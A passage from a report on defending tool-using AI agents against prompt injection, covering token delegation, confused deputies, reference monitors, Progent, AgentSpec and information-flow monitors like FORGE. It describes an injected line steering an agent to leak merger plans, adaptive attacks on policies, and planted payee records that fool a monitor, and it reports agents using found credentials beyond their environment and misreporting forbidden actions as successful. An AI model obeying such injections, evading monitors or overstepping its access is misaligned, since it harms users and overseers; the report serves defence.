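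1. The harness sends the user's browser to the authorization server with a request to read the vendor-documents folder. The request includes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of a random secret that the harness has just generated.
2. The user logs in at the authorization server, sees what the agent wants and approves it. The password never reaches the agent.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with a one-time code.
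4. The harness presents the code and the random secret. The server checks the secret against the hash, so a thief who has intercepted only the code gets nothing. It then issues an access token that names the file service, permits reading in that one folder and expires in ten minutes.
5. When the model proposes to read the document, the harness attaches the token to the request. The model never needs to see it.
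6. The file service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired, meant for this service and broad enough for the request. It then returns the document.
7. The agent gives the summarising to a sub-agent. The harness sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a weaker one, which permits reading only this document and expires in two minutes. The new token names both the user, whose authority it carries, and the sub-agent, which is acting.
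8. If the sub-agent asks for the merger plans, the file service refuses.

The narrowing in step 7 is called *attenuation*. OAuth's token exchange allows it but doesn't enforce it, so a badly configured server could issue a new token with the same permissions as the old one. Surapani and colleagues therefore don't count OAuth as guaranteeing that authority shrinks at each hop. Some capability tokens do guarantee this. For example, the holder of a Biscuit token can add a block of restrictions before passing the token on, and added blocks can only reduce its permissions.

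OAuth permissions are also often coarse. A scope such as `email.send` doesn't specify the recipient or the task. The Rich Authorization Requests extension allows more detail, but someone still has to translate "summarise and send the report" into those details, and no standard defines how. If the model does this after reading the vendor's document, the hidden line may influence which permissions the agent requests.

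Many access tokens work for whoever holds them. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy is useful, and Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a copy can't be used without the key. Thakker warned Help Net Security that a refresh token, which a client uses to obtain new access tokens, is a long-lived secret if it sits in the same environment. Short lifetimes and proof-of-possession don't limit misuse by the agent that rightfully holds the token. Even if the token expires in ten minutes, the agent can read a file and email it in seconds.

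### The confused deputy

In 1988 Norm Hardy described a case from a commercial time-sharing computer. The operators had given a compiler permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing data was destroyed.

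Hardy called the compiler a *confused deputy*. It had authority from both the operators and the user, and when it opened the output file, nothing in the request specified whose authority it was using.

An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position, which is why David C describes the model as a confusable deputy. In the running example, the agent uses its own permissions on the attacker's behalf, and the mail service receives a genuine token from a known agent that has permission to send email. A legitimate summary would arrive with the same token. A valid credential is therefore good evidence that the agent may send email, but no evidence that the user wanted this email sent.

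Agents are harder to fix than the compiler because a model's choice depends on everything in its prompt and can vary between runs, whereas the compiler ran a fixed program and a programmer could find the flaw by reading the code. An agent's authority may also pass through several components. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance sub-agent but omits the restriction that the task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

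Hiding credentials from the model doesn't solve this problem. A proxy can prevent the agent from leaking a credential by attaching it to each request after the request leaves the agent. But a proxy that does this for any request is, as Thakker puts it, "a confused deputy waiting for instructions", so it needs its own restrictions, such as a list of permitted destinations.

Hardy's remedy was capabilities. If users had to give the compiler an open file instead of a file name, nobody could direct it to the billing records without already having permission to write there. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a confused deputy cannot arise under a strict capability discipline, but this seems too strong for agents. A user might give an agent one capability to read the confidential file for a briefing and another to send email for a reply to the vendor. The agent properly holds both, but a hidden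 line in the vendor's message could still get it to email the file's contents. Capabilities would still be a large improvement because they would put everything unrelated to the task out of reach, but the review found no agent framework that enforces them from end to end.

### What current architectures leave open

Surapani and colleagues rate three arrangements against seven requirements:

- **MCP with OAuth.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol through which agents find and call tools. The tool server checks a token on every request.
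- **Amazon Bedrock Agents.** This managed cloud platform runs each agent under a role in Amazon's permission system.
- **Cross-organization workflow.** An agent at one company delegates part of a task to an agent at another, and the companies share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or logs.

| Requirement | MCP with OAuth | Bedrock Agents | Cross-organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each action to a chain of principals | partial | substantial | none |
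| Delegate authority explicitly | substantial | partial | none |
| Narrow authority at every hop | none | none | none |
| Limit what the agent can learn by combining sources | none | none | none |
| Expire and revoke authority | substantial | substantial | none |
| Check each call independently of the model | substantial | substantial | none |
| Keep tamper-resistant, attributable records | partial | substantial | none |

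The ratings are based on specifications and documentation, not tests. The reviewers found no documented cross-organization implementation to rate, so they constructed that case themselves. Its column of "none" therefore reflects how poorly the standards fit together more than how any real system performs.

MCP's July 2026 revision lets an agent start with narrow permissions and request more when a server refuses an operation because the agent lacks them. This sensibly avoids granting too much in advance, but it covers only the connection between the agent's software and the tool server. On Bedrock, every call passes through Amazon's permission check, which can attribute the call to the agent's role, but the role doesn't identify the human who made the request. When one Bedrock agent calls another, it uses the permissions attached to its role rather than a subset of those the user delegated.

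All three have gaps because components pass along the credential without a description of the task. In the reviewers' example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500, and a sub-agent charges $847 to the user's card. The payment service can check the token and perhaps the amount, but it has no standard way to verify that the user authorised only a flight to Tokyo.

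An assistant that combines calendar, location and contact data may infer a relationship that none of these sources reveals alone. Each read is authorized separately, so checking reads one at a time can't detect this problem. The review found no mechanism that limits an assistant's total access based on the original task.

Architectures also differ in who decides when the agent uses its authority:

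- If the agent simply carries its token, work is fast, but a confused deputy meets little resistance.
- If the user approves each action, the decision depends on how carefully the user reads. NIST compares this to attackers who flood people with login prompts until somebody taps "allow".
- If the server evaluates both the agent and the user on every request, the check is stronger, but servers and identity providers need shared standards to do it.

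Surapani and colleagues suggest matching the control to the risk of the operation. A narrow token would be enough for low-risk reads, the server would check medium-risk operations, and a person would approve payments, deletions and external messages. In the running example, the email would then wait for the user's approval, and the user would have to notice the outside address.

### NIST's project on agent identity

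In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would cover:

- distinguishing agents from human users
- granting agents permissions and enforcing them
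- linking each agent to the user it acts for
- logging what agents do
- tracking where prompts and data came from

The candidate standards include OAuth, MCP and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software a cryptographic identity. The initial project would cover agents inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and what can limit the damage after a prompt injection. The planned result is a practice guide with example implementations built from commercially available products.

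The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In March, a community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) responded to a separate NIST request and described a gap between the fine-grained access management that agents need and what organizations have deployed. NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on the comments on the concept paper and recommended separate agent identities, short-lived credentials and narrow permissions. Companies can build most of these with existing standards. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

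*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in the series, set out ten principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update, they call for each agent to have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and for minimal, temporary and revocable access. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. To guard against confused deputies, NIST recommends combining delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic access decisions. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle. The demonstrations and the practice guide are still to come, so companies don't yet have a reference design that NIST has built and tested.

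### What a grant guarantees

If every resource checks every request correctly and the agent can't obtain other credentials, the agent can carry out only the operations its credentials permit. Like FORGE's guarantee, this one is conditional but holds no matter how an attacker misleads the model.

Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. The assistant proposes a call to the HR system. The call fails because the user delegated only permission to read the calendar, even if nobody recognises the invitation as an attack.

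The condition about other credentials is easy to overlook. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during security evaluations. The agents found working Hugging Face credentials and exploited vulnerabilities, which let them reach systems outside their intended environment. A limit on the credentials OpenAI issued to the agents would not have covered the ones they found. G can also grow without review, for example when an administrator connects email to an agent that the company approved only for reading a calendar.

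The guarantee does not restrict which operations in G the agent performs, in what order, or for whose benefit. If G includes reading the confidential file and sending email to anyone, the leak in the running example succeeds even though every permission check works correctly. Enterprise Security Tech describes guidance that warns of similar cases, in which compromised agents with excessive permissions approve payments or modify contracts and still look legitimate in audit logs.

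A company should therefore judge a permission by the worst thing somebody could do with it. Removing the agent's access to the confidential file stops this leak, and doesn't affect the agent's work if it only summarises vendor documents. If the agent also has to prepare briefings from confidential files, the company can't remove its file access or its ability to send email without losing useful work. The company then needs rules that take account of the email's recipient and what the agent has already read.

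## Rules checked before each action

To apply a rule like "no outside email after opening a confidential file", some component has to keep a record of what the agent has done and check each new action against it. James Anderson described the basic design in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force and called it a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues use his three requirements as a checklist for agents:

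- Every access goes through the monitor (complete mediation).
- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- The monitor is small enough for people to verify.

In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and its tools. If data can leave by a route the monitor doesn't cover, mediation is incomplete. The size requirement is a reason not to use a model as the judge, because nobody can verify a large neural network the way they can verify a few hundred lines of code. Letting a language model write the rules also makes this requirement harder to meet, even if a simple program applies them.

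### One decision, step by step

Suppose the company in the running example adopts this rule: the agent may email colleagues freely, but it may email outsiders only if it hasn't opened a confidential file during the run. When the model proposes the email to the attacker, the monitor does the following:

1. It intercepts the call. The harness hands the proposed `send_email` to the monitor instead of running it, so nothing has left the company yet.
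2. It gathers facts. The recipient's address is in the call itself. The list of company domains comes from a directory, and the monitor's own record shows that the agent has opened a file labelled confidential.
3. It evaluates the policy. A program applies the rule to these facts and finds that the recipient is an outsider and that the agent has opened a confidential file.
4. It acts on the result. A monitor can allow the call, deny it, alter it (for example by removing an attachment) or hold it until a person decides. Here it denies the call.

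A denial usually doesn't end the run. The harness returns an error message in place of the tool's result, and the model may try another action. A clear message helps an agent working as intended find a permitted alternative, but it also reveals to a hijacked agent which actions are blocked.

### Safety properties

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is observe a run step by step and stop it. Such a monitor has no information about future steps, or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. He proved that it can enforce only *safety properties*. These are rules whose every violation shows in some finite beginning of the run, after which no continuation can repair it. (The term is technical, and the rule need not have anything to do with anyone's safety.)

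Write G for the set of runs that a rule permits, and σ[..i] for the first i steps of a run σ. G is a safety property if

for every run σ outside G, there is some i such that σ[..i] followed by τ is outside G, for every continuation τ.

Schneider illustrates this with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. If we restrict it to secret files, a machine with two states can enforce it:

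| Current state | Agent reads a secret | Agent sends over the network | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secret read | allow, move to "secret read" | allow | allow |
| Secret read | allow | stop the run | allow |

In the running example, the machine starts in "no secret read" and stays there when the agent opens the vendor's document. When the agent opens the confidential file, the machine moves to "secret read", and it stops the run when the agent tries to send the email. The machine needs only one bit of memory, and the vendor's hidden text has no effect on its decision.

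The machine would also stop a harmless email to a colleague if the agent had opened a secret file an hour earlier for another purpose. The company wants to keep secret information from reaching outsiders, which is harder to enforce. If the agent emails a vendor "let's meet on Tuesday", the email leaks information if the agent would have written "Wednesday" had the secret file been different. Checking this requires comparing the actual run with other possible runs, but the monitor has only the actual one. Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, which stops leaks but also blocks some harmless actions. A stricter rule is always available, because blocking every action violates no safety property.

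"Every request is eventually answered" fails for a different reason. If a user has waited an hour, or even a week, the agent hasn't broken the rule, because the answer may still come. No finite beginning of the run shows a violation, so there is never a moment when the monitor should step in. Rules that any finite run can still go on to satisfy are called *liveness properties*.

By contrast, "every request is answered within sixty seconds" is a safety property, because the deadline makes a violation visible at second 61. But a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce this rule, because stopping the agent at second 59 doesn't produce an answer. By the theorem, every rule that such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but the converse is false.

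The result also means that two of these monitors checking the same run enforce both rules. In a large organization, the security and finance teams can therefore write and maintain their rules separately.

### Monitors that hold back or insert actions

A monitor that can do more than stop the run can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf.

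Suppose every payment must have an entry in the accounts, and the agent normally pays first and writes the entry afterwards. A monitor that can only stop the run must either allow the payment and risk the agent crashing before it writes the entry, or stop an agent that may have been about to comply. An edit automaton can hold the payment back until the agent writes the entry and then release both, so no payment is made if the agent never writes the entry.

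Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce some liveness properties and some rules that are neither safety nor liveness properties. They require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that the actions it lets through always obey the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it doesn't change the meaning of runs that already obeyed the rule.

Holding actions back is harder with agents than in theory, because the agent loop feeds each result into the next prompt. If an accounts entry needs the payment's confirmation number, the agent can't write the entry while the monitor is holding the payment. Inserting actions can also satisfy a rule without helping anyone. A monitor could ensure that every request gets an answer by sending "We couldn't complete your request" to everyone who has waited too long.

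### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee of a reference monitor is conditional. If

- every relevant action passes the check before it takes effect,
- the facts that the check uses are true,
- the written policy forbids what its authors meant to forbid, and
- the monitor works correctly and nobody has tampered with it,

then no run contains an action that the policy's authors meant to forbid.

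FORGE's guarantee, described earlier, covers only the rules as written, not what their authors intended. A company usually cares about the intention, but no proof can establish that the rules match it, because the intention doesn't exist in a form that a program can check. People have to review the rules and test them on examples.

A monitor checks each call only against the written rule, so it applies a wrong rule as consistently as a right one. Suppose an administrator wants to allow email only to company addresses and writes a pattern that accepts any address containing `company.com`. The pattern also accepts `ann@company.com.attacker.net`, so the monitor will allow email to that address every time, whereas a person reading the address might notice something odd.

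### Progent

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a rule system for tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. For the running example, a policy might contain two rules:

```
allow read_file  when { path == "vendor/offer.pdf" }
allow send_email when { to == "manager@company.com" }
```

Progent checks rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule matches. With this policy, the agent can't open the confidential file, and it couldn't email the attacker even if it had the contents. Depending on the rule, a blocked call ends the run, goes to the user for a decision, or returns an error message to the model.

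Nobody can write such specific rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. It produces the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. But agents often discover what they need halfway through a task. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, which include reading the inbox and posting a summary on Slack. The language model then has to propose a new policy after reading text that an attacker may have written.

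Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new policies. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A solver, which is a program that decides logical questions like this one exactly, checks whether

A(new policy) ⊆ A(old policy)

If an update only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. If it would allow any new call, somebody has to approve it. The set of allowed calls can never grow without approval, even if injected text fully controls the model that writes the updates. Shi and colleagues call this *monotonic confinement*.

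The property limits how the set grows but not its initial size. In the Slack example, the approved update allows messages to any Slack user until the agent has looked up the right name and a further update narrows the rule. Until then, a message to an attacker would comply with the policy.

The protection also depends on who approves the updates. On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. But in this experiment the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects how well a language model writes policies, and is little evidence about monotonic confinement, which has no effect when every request for more permissions is approved. The rate was 2.5% when Shi and colleagues switched updates off, and 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of updates were expansions,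 so reviewing them may be manageable.

An outside assessment, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), warns that hostile tool results may loosen the policy through the update mechanism, and that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. With the solver, the risk from updates depends on who approves them. The solver can't stop attacks that need no extra permissions, which Shi and colleagues exclude from their claims. For example, an attacker might steer a shopping agent towards his own product among several valid ones. Progent also doesn't address harm done by text alone, such as a false summary.

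### An attack designed for Progent

Many filters looked better against fixed benchmark attacks than they were, so Progent should also be tested against attackers who know about it. Shi and colleagues ran some of these tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues independently repeated this kind of test with a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the policies. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that somebody had already authorised, to try to get the policy-writing model to add it to the rules.

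They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo application areas, combined each task with every injection for that area, and ran the whole study three times:

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking: attack succeeds | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack: attack succeeds | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work: attack succeeds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
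| Mean: attack succeeds | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean: tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. This is encouraging, but the attack may have been weak, because the researchers suspect that its polite wording also made the agent less likely to obey the injection. They tried only one handwritten template, whereas the attack that broke most of the filters was automated. The office tasks add nothing to the comparison, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defence.

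The most important missing test is an attack that uses only calls the policy already allows. With the checks in place, agents also completed many fewer tasks and made about fifteen times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds agent-security tools of this kind, and their results had not been peer-reviewed.

### AgentSpec

Progent blocks whatever no rule allows. AgentSpec, a rule language from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, works the other way round and lets the agent proceed unless a rule intervenes. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response:

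```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

In an example from the AgentSpec paper, a rule checks whether the recipient of a money transfer belongs to the user's family before the agent sends it, and asks the user to confirm if not. The user often sends money to a son called Bob, and the rule guards against the agent picking a different Bob. A rule can also stop the run, perform a substitute action, or have the language model reconsider its plan. The last option gives the decision back to the model, so it doesn't offer the same kind of guarantee as the others.

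AgentSpec can react to changes in the world as well as to proposed actions, which is useful when an agent controls a machine. In tests, a household robot received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. It carried out up to 79% of them without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none with rules. The rules reduced its success on safe tasks slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. For agents that write and run code, the rules caught more than 90% of unsafe programs.

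Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the descriptions of the risks in the test sets. The results therefore show that the language can express the necessary rules, but not that anyone would have thought of them in advance. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of eight traffic violations.

A rule is only as good as the functions it uses to check actions, such as `is_destructive_cmd`, which a developer has to write. If that function only looks for the Unix deletion command `rm`, it will miss a program that deletes the same folder with Python's `shutil.rmtree`. The monitor would then wrongly treat the program as non-destructive, even though the rule itself is what its author intended.

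### When blocking an action saves the task

Enforcement usually prevents some useful work, as it did with FORGE and Progent, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a case in which simple checks raised task success. The tests used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and is judged by the final state of the database. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. If the agent cancels a non-refundable booking, the tool reports no error and the agent may tell the customer that the request succeeded. In tests with GPT-4o-mini, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

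The researchers added four checks, called gates, which are short programs that read a proposed change and the current database, then allow or reject the change. Across 250 runs, the gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%. With new random seeds and 750 runs per condition, the gain was almost the same, at 12.3 percentage points. The estimated chance that a task succeeds five times out of five rose even more, from 8% to 26%.

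The gates helped because this benchmark counts a forbidden change as a failure. A rejected agent can try again, but on one task it kept running into the gate and never found a permitted solution. Some of the gain may also come from the error message, which describes what was wrong. In the benchmark's retail section, where the tools already reject forbidden requests, the gates produced no improvement.

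One task shows the advantage of reading the database instead of the conversation. In it, a customer lies about a booking to get a cancellation that the rules don't allow. Agents with gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without gates did so in at most one of 16.

Reddy and colleagues also checked whether each gate had blocked the right things, by comparing its rejections with the correct solution to each task:

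| Gate | Changes blocked | Rightly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage rules | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count can't change | 9 | 9 |

The baggage gate was as deterministic as the others, but its rule was wrong, and 40 of its 42 rejections were mistakes. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered task success, so nearly all the benefit came from a single well-written rule.

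The gates also fall short of a reference monitor because the harness lets a change go ahead if a gate crashes. This keeps a bug from blocking legitimate work, but an attacker who can make a gate crash can get past it. The evidence comes from only one airline benchmark, and the researchers tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for. With the stronger GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran that experiment only once.

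### Rules about several steps

Each gate mostly checks one change against the current database. Many attacks can only be recognised from the order of events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether formal rules about past events can catch these attacks in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They wrote the rules in a temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "every deletion comes after an approval", and ran an existing monitor, MonPoly, over recorded runs from earlier benchmarks. No agent ran during the study, so it shows what the rules would have flagged but not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

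Five general rules required prior approval for deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings. Some of the recordings they were tested on came from STAC, a collection of 483 attacks that each combine individually harmless calls into a harmful sequence. The rules flagged the final, harmful step in 71.8% of these attacks. In AgentDojo recordings with GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could pick out runs for a person to review, but flag too many harmless runs to be used for blocking.

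The false alarms arose largely because AgentDojo's recorded runs contain no user approvals. The user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so a rule against unapproved payments flagged every payment. In the original τ-bench, where customers talk with the agent throughout, the user gave permission before a change in 52.5% of the recorded runs.

A rule that used information the recordings did contain worked better. Instead of flagging every bank transfer, it flagged only transfers to a payee who hadn't appeared earlier in the account data:

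| Rule, on banking runs | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five general rules | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

This model had only about 25 harmless banking runs, but the improvement also appeared in a pool of 700 harmless runs from many models.

Kekatos and colleagues then attacked the monitor. The unknown-payee rule treated a payee as known if the name appeared in the run in the format of an account record, which an attacker can imitate. They planted one line in that format, naming the attacker as a payee, in each of the 403 banking runs that the rule had flagged. The rule then passed 94% of them. A similar line defeated the equivalent rule for email recipients in 99% of cases.

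The rule failed because one of the facts it used was false. The monitor and the logic were correct. MonPoly's results on the STAC recordings had all matched those of a version with a machine-checked proof of correctness, but a proof about the monitor doesn't show that the facts are true.

The researchers fixed this by counting a payee as known only if the name came back in response to a lookup that the agent had made. The planted lines then had no effect. On ordinary recordings, the repaired rule flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as the original, so a benchmark without an attack on the monitor would have rated the two versions equally good. The repaired rule still depends on the system that answers the lookup. An attacker who can write to the company's list of payees can add his own account, and the monitor will treat it as known.

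## Rules that follow data from source to destination

The repaired payee rule worked because it checked where a name came from as well as the name itself. *Information-flow control* extends this idea to everything an agent handles. It attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on whenever the data moves or influences something else, and checks the label before the data leaves the company.

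In the running example, an email to the outside address is harmless if its body depends only on the vendor's document, and a leak if it also depends on the confidential file. The function name, the recipient and the agent's credentials are the same in both cases. A label distinguishes the two emails even if the agent has paraphrased, translated or encoded the merger plans, because the label doesn't depend on wording. This requires some component to track the *provenance* of each action, meaning the earlier inputs and events that may have influenced it.

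### Labels and joins

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, built a monitor for agents that run shell commands. Its policy labels data on two scales, with the more restrictive labels on the right:

- confidentiality: Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret
- integrity: Trusted < Untrusted

A full label is a pair, such as (Public, Untrusted) for the vendor's document and (Secret, Trusted) for the confidential file. One label is at or below another, written ⊑, if it is at or below it on both scales. Neither of these labels is at or below the other, because the document is less confidential but less trustworthy.

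When data from two sources mixes, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written ⊔. This is the lowest label that is at or above both, so it takes the more restrictive value on each scale:

(Public, Untrusted) ⊔ (Secret, Trusted) = (Secret, Untrusted)

An email written from both files therefore counts as secret and as possibly influenced by a stranger. People call data *tainted* when it picks up a restrictive label this way.

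Mixing data can only push labels up, so an agent that reads many files tends to end up with the most restrictive label and can then do very little. Many systems therefore allow *declassification*, a deliberate step that lowers a label, for example after a person decides that a summary of a secret report is fit to send. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of information flow in agents, warns that reviewers should examine exactly these relaxations. Sistla and colleagues left declassification out because their policy didn't need it.

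### Why harmless actions get blocked

Ideally, a monitor would block an email only if the secret had really affected it. Let s be the secret, p everything else that determines the run (including the model's random choices), and Out(p, s) everything that outsiders receive. The agent leaks nothing about the secret if

Out(p, s) = Out(p, s′) for all p, s and s′.

This condition is known as *non-interference*. It compares several runs, which a monitor of a single run can't do, as the previous section explained. Sistla and colleagues state this limit for their own system. (AttriGuard, described earlier, does run the agent twice, but one comparison can't cover every possible secret.)

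Monitors therefore track what *may* have affected an action. With a language model, this estimate is very cautious, because everything in the prompt can influence every word the model writes, and nobody can show from a reply that a given paragraph of the prompt had no effect on it. To be safe, a monitor has to apply a secret's label to everything the model writes after reading the secret, even a message like "Thanks, we've received your offer".

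### The running example as a graph

FORGE, the monitor by Palumbo and colleagues, records a run as a graph of events, with an arrow from each event to any later one that it may have influenced. A message from the model depends on every message in its prompt, and a tool's result depends on the call. The running example has seven events:

| Event | What happens | Depends directly on | Tainted | Has secret |
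|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | A system message opens the session | nothing | no | no |
| v1 | The user asks for a summary | v0 | no | no |
| v2 | The agent calls for the vendor's document | v0, v1 | no | no |
| v3 | The file system returns it, hidden line included | v2 | yes | no |
| v4 | The agent calls for the confidential file | v0 to v3 | yes | no |
| v5 | The file system returns its contents | v4 | yes | yes |
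| v6 | The agent proposes an email to an outsider | v0 to v5 | yes | yes |

The last two columns follow from rules in Datalog, a logic language that researchers first developed for querying databases. In the rules below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), HasSecret(d).
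Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

When the agent proposes v6, FORGE holds the call and works out the answer:

1. The vendor's document is untrusted input, so v3 is tainted.
2. The email depends on v3, so v6 is tainted.
3. The confidential file is sensitive input, so v5 has a secret, and v6 has one too because it depends on v5.
4. The email goes to an outsider, so all three conditions of the last rule hold and FORGE denies it.

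The second and fourth rules are recursive, so labels pass along chains of any length, for example when a sub-agent reads the file and reports to the agent that sends the email. Datalog still finishes and gives a single answer on any finite set of facts.

Without v4 and v5, the same email would be tainted but contain no secret, and FORGE would allow it. The rule also allows an email that contains a secret but has no untrusted influence. That is reasonable in a defence against prompt injection, because the user may have asked for the email. But an agent that misunderstands its user could still leak the file.

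For a single agent, this graph leads to much the same decisions as a machine with two bits of memory, one recording whether the agent has read something untrusted and the other whether it has read a secret, because every new message depends on the whole history. The graph is more useful when several agents work at once. Suppose one agent reads the merger plans while another, which receives nothing from the first, emails a vendor about an unrelated document. The secret comes before the email in a chronological log, but no path connects them in the graph, so the email is allowed.

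FORGE's guarantee depends on two invariants, complete mediation and *faithful observation*, which correspond to the first two of the four assumptions in the previous section. Faithful observation requires the recorded events, dependencies and identities to be correct. An extra arrow in the graph only causes more blocking, but a missing arrow can let a leak through. For instance, if the monitor checked v6 before recording v5, it would find no secret. FORGE therefore waits until the graph contains everything that may have influenced the action. This protection can fail if a function starts several tasks at once and they exchange messages that FORGE hasn't yet recorded.

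### Translating a written policy

Few companies write their policies in Datalog, so Palumbo and colleagues have a language model translate them from English. They then check the result in four ways:

1. They split the English policy into numbered requirements. Every requirement must have a rule, and every rule must name its requirement.
2. A model that sees only the rule describes it in English, and the system compares this description with the original requirement.
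3. The system checks the rule's assumptions about the data against recorded runs. A rule that looks for a field that doesn't exist never fires and produces no error.
4. A model judge reads the English policy and labels the decisions in recorded runs. The translation goes through revisions until it agrees with the judge or somebody finds that the judge was wrong.

The airline policy from τ²-bench was translated into rules five times, and each version was run five times on each of three new tasks. Two versions completed all 15 runs, as did a handwritten policy, and the worst completed 10. Seven of the eight failures came from one task, where the translated rules blocked a legitimate cancellation.

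The airline's policy requires particular reasons for a cancellation only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The failed translations required a reason every time, or a confirmation in the customer's latest message. The fourth check missed this because the recordings contained three attempted cancellations and the judge had labelled all of them as violations, so even a rule against every cancellation would have agreed with the judge. The same model also translated and judged, so a mistake it made in both roles would go unnoticed.

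### What FORGE stopped, and what it cost

The merger-plan leak succeeded in all five trials without FORGE and in none of the 15 trials with it, five under each of three configurations. One configuration used the rule above, and the other two used a military scheme from the 1970s in which an agent may read only files at or below its clearance and write only to recipients at or above it. The agent also completed its harmless task every time, but that task was an email to a colleague, which the rule above never blocks, so it was an easy test of whether FORGE interferes with legitimate work. The average time per scenario rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds.

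AgentDojo was a harder test. Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o through 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked ones, five times each. In all the configurations below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself makes attacks less successful:

| Added defence | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
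| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules about each argument's origin | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, stricter flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The stricter policy comes from FIDES, an earlier information-flow system. The policy forbids every call with consequences once the agent has read anything untrusted. Two thirds of office tasks fail under it because most of them involve reading something a stranger could have written.

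Palumbo and colleagues' own policy tracks the origin of each argument separately. The agent may email `manager@company.com` if the address is in the user's request, even after it has read the vendor's document, but FORGE denies the call if the address appears only in that document. Origin isn't enough to decide every case. When a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the agent has to take the file's name from a listing, where every name has the same origin. FORGE therefore works out the largest file itself and checks that the agent chose it. It also refuses if any listing in the run shows a different file as the largest, because after one deletion the next file becomes the largest.

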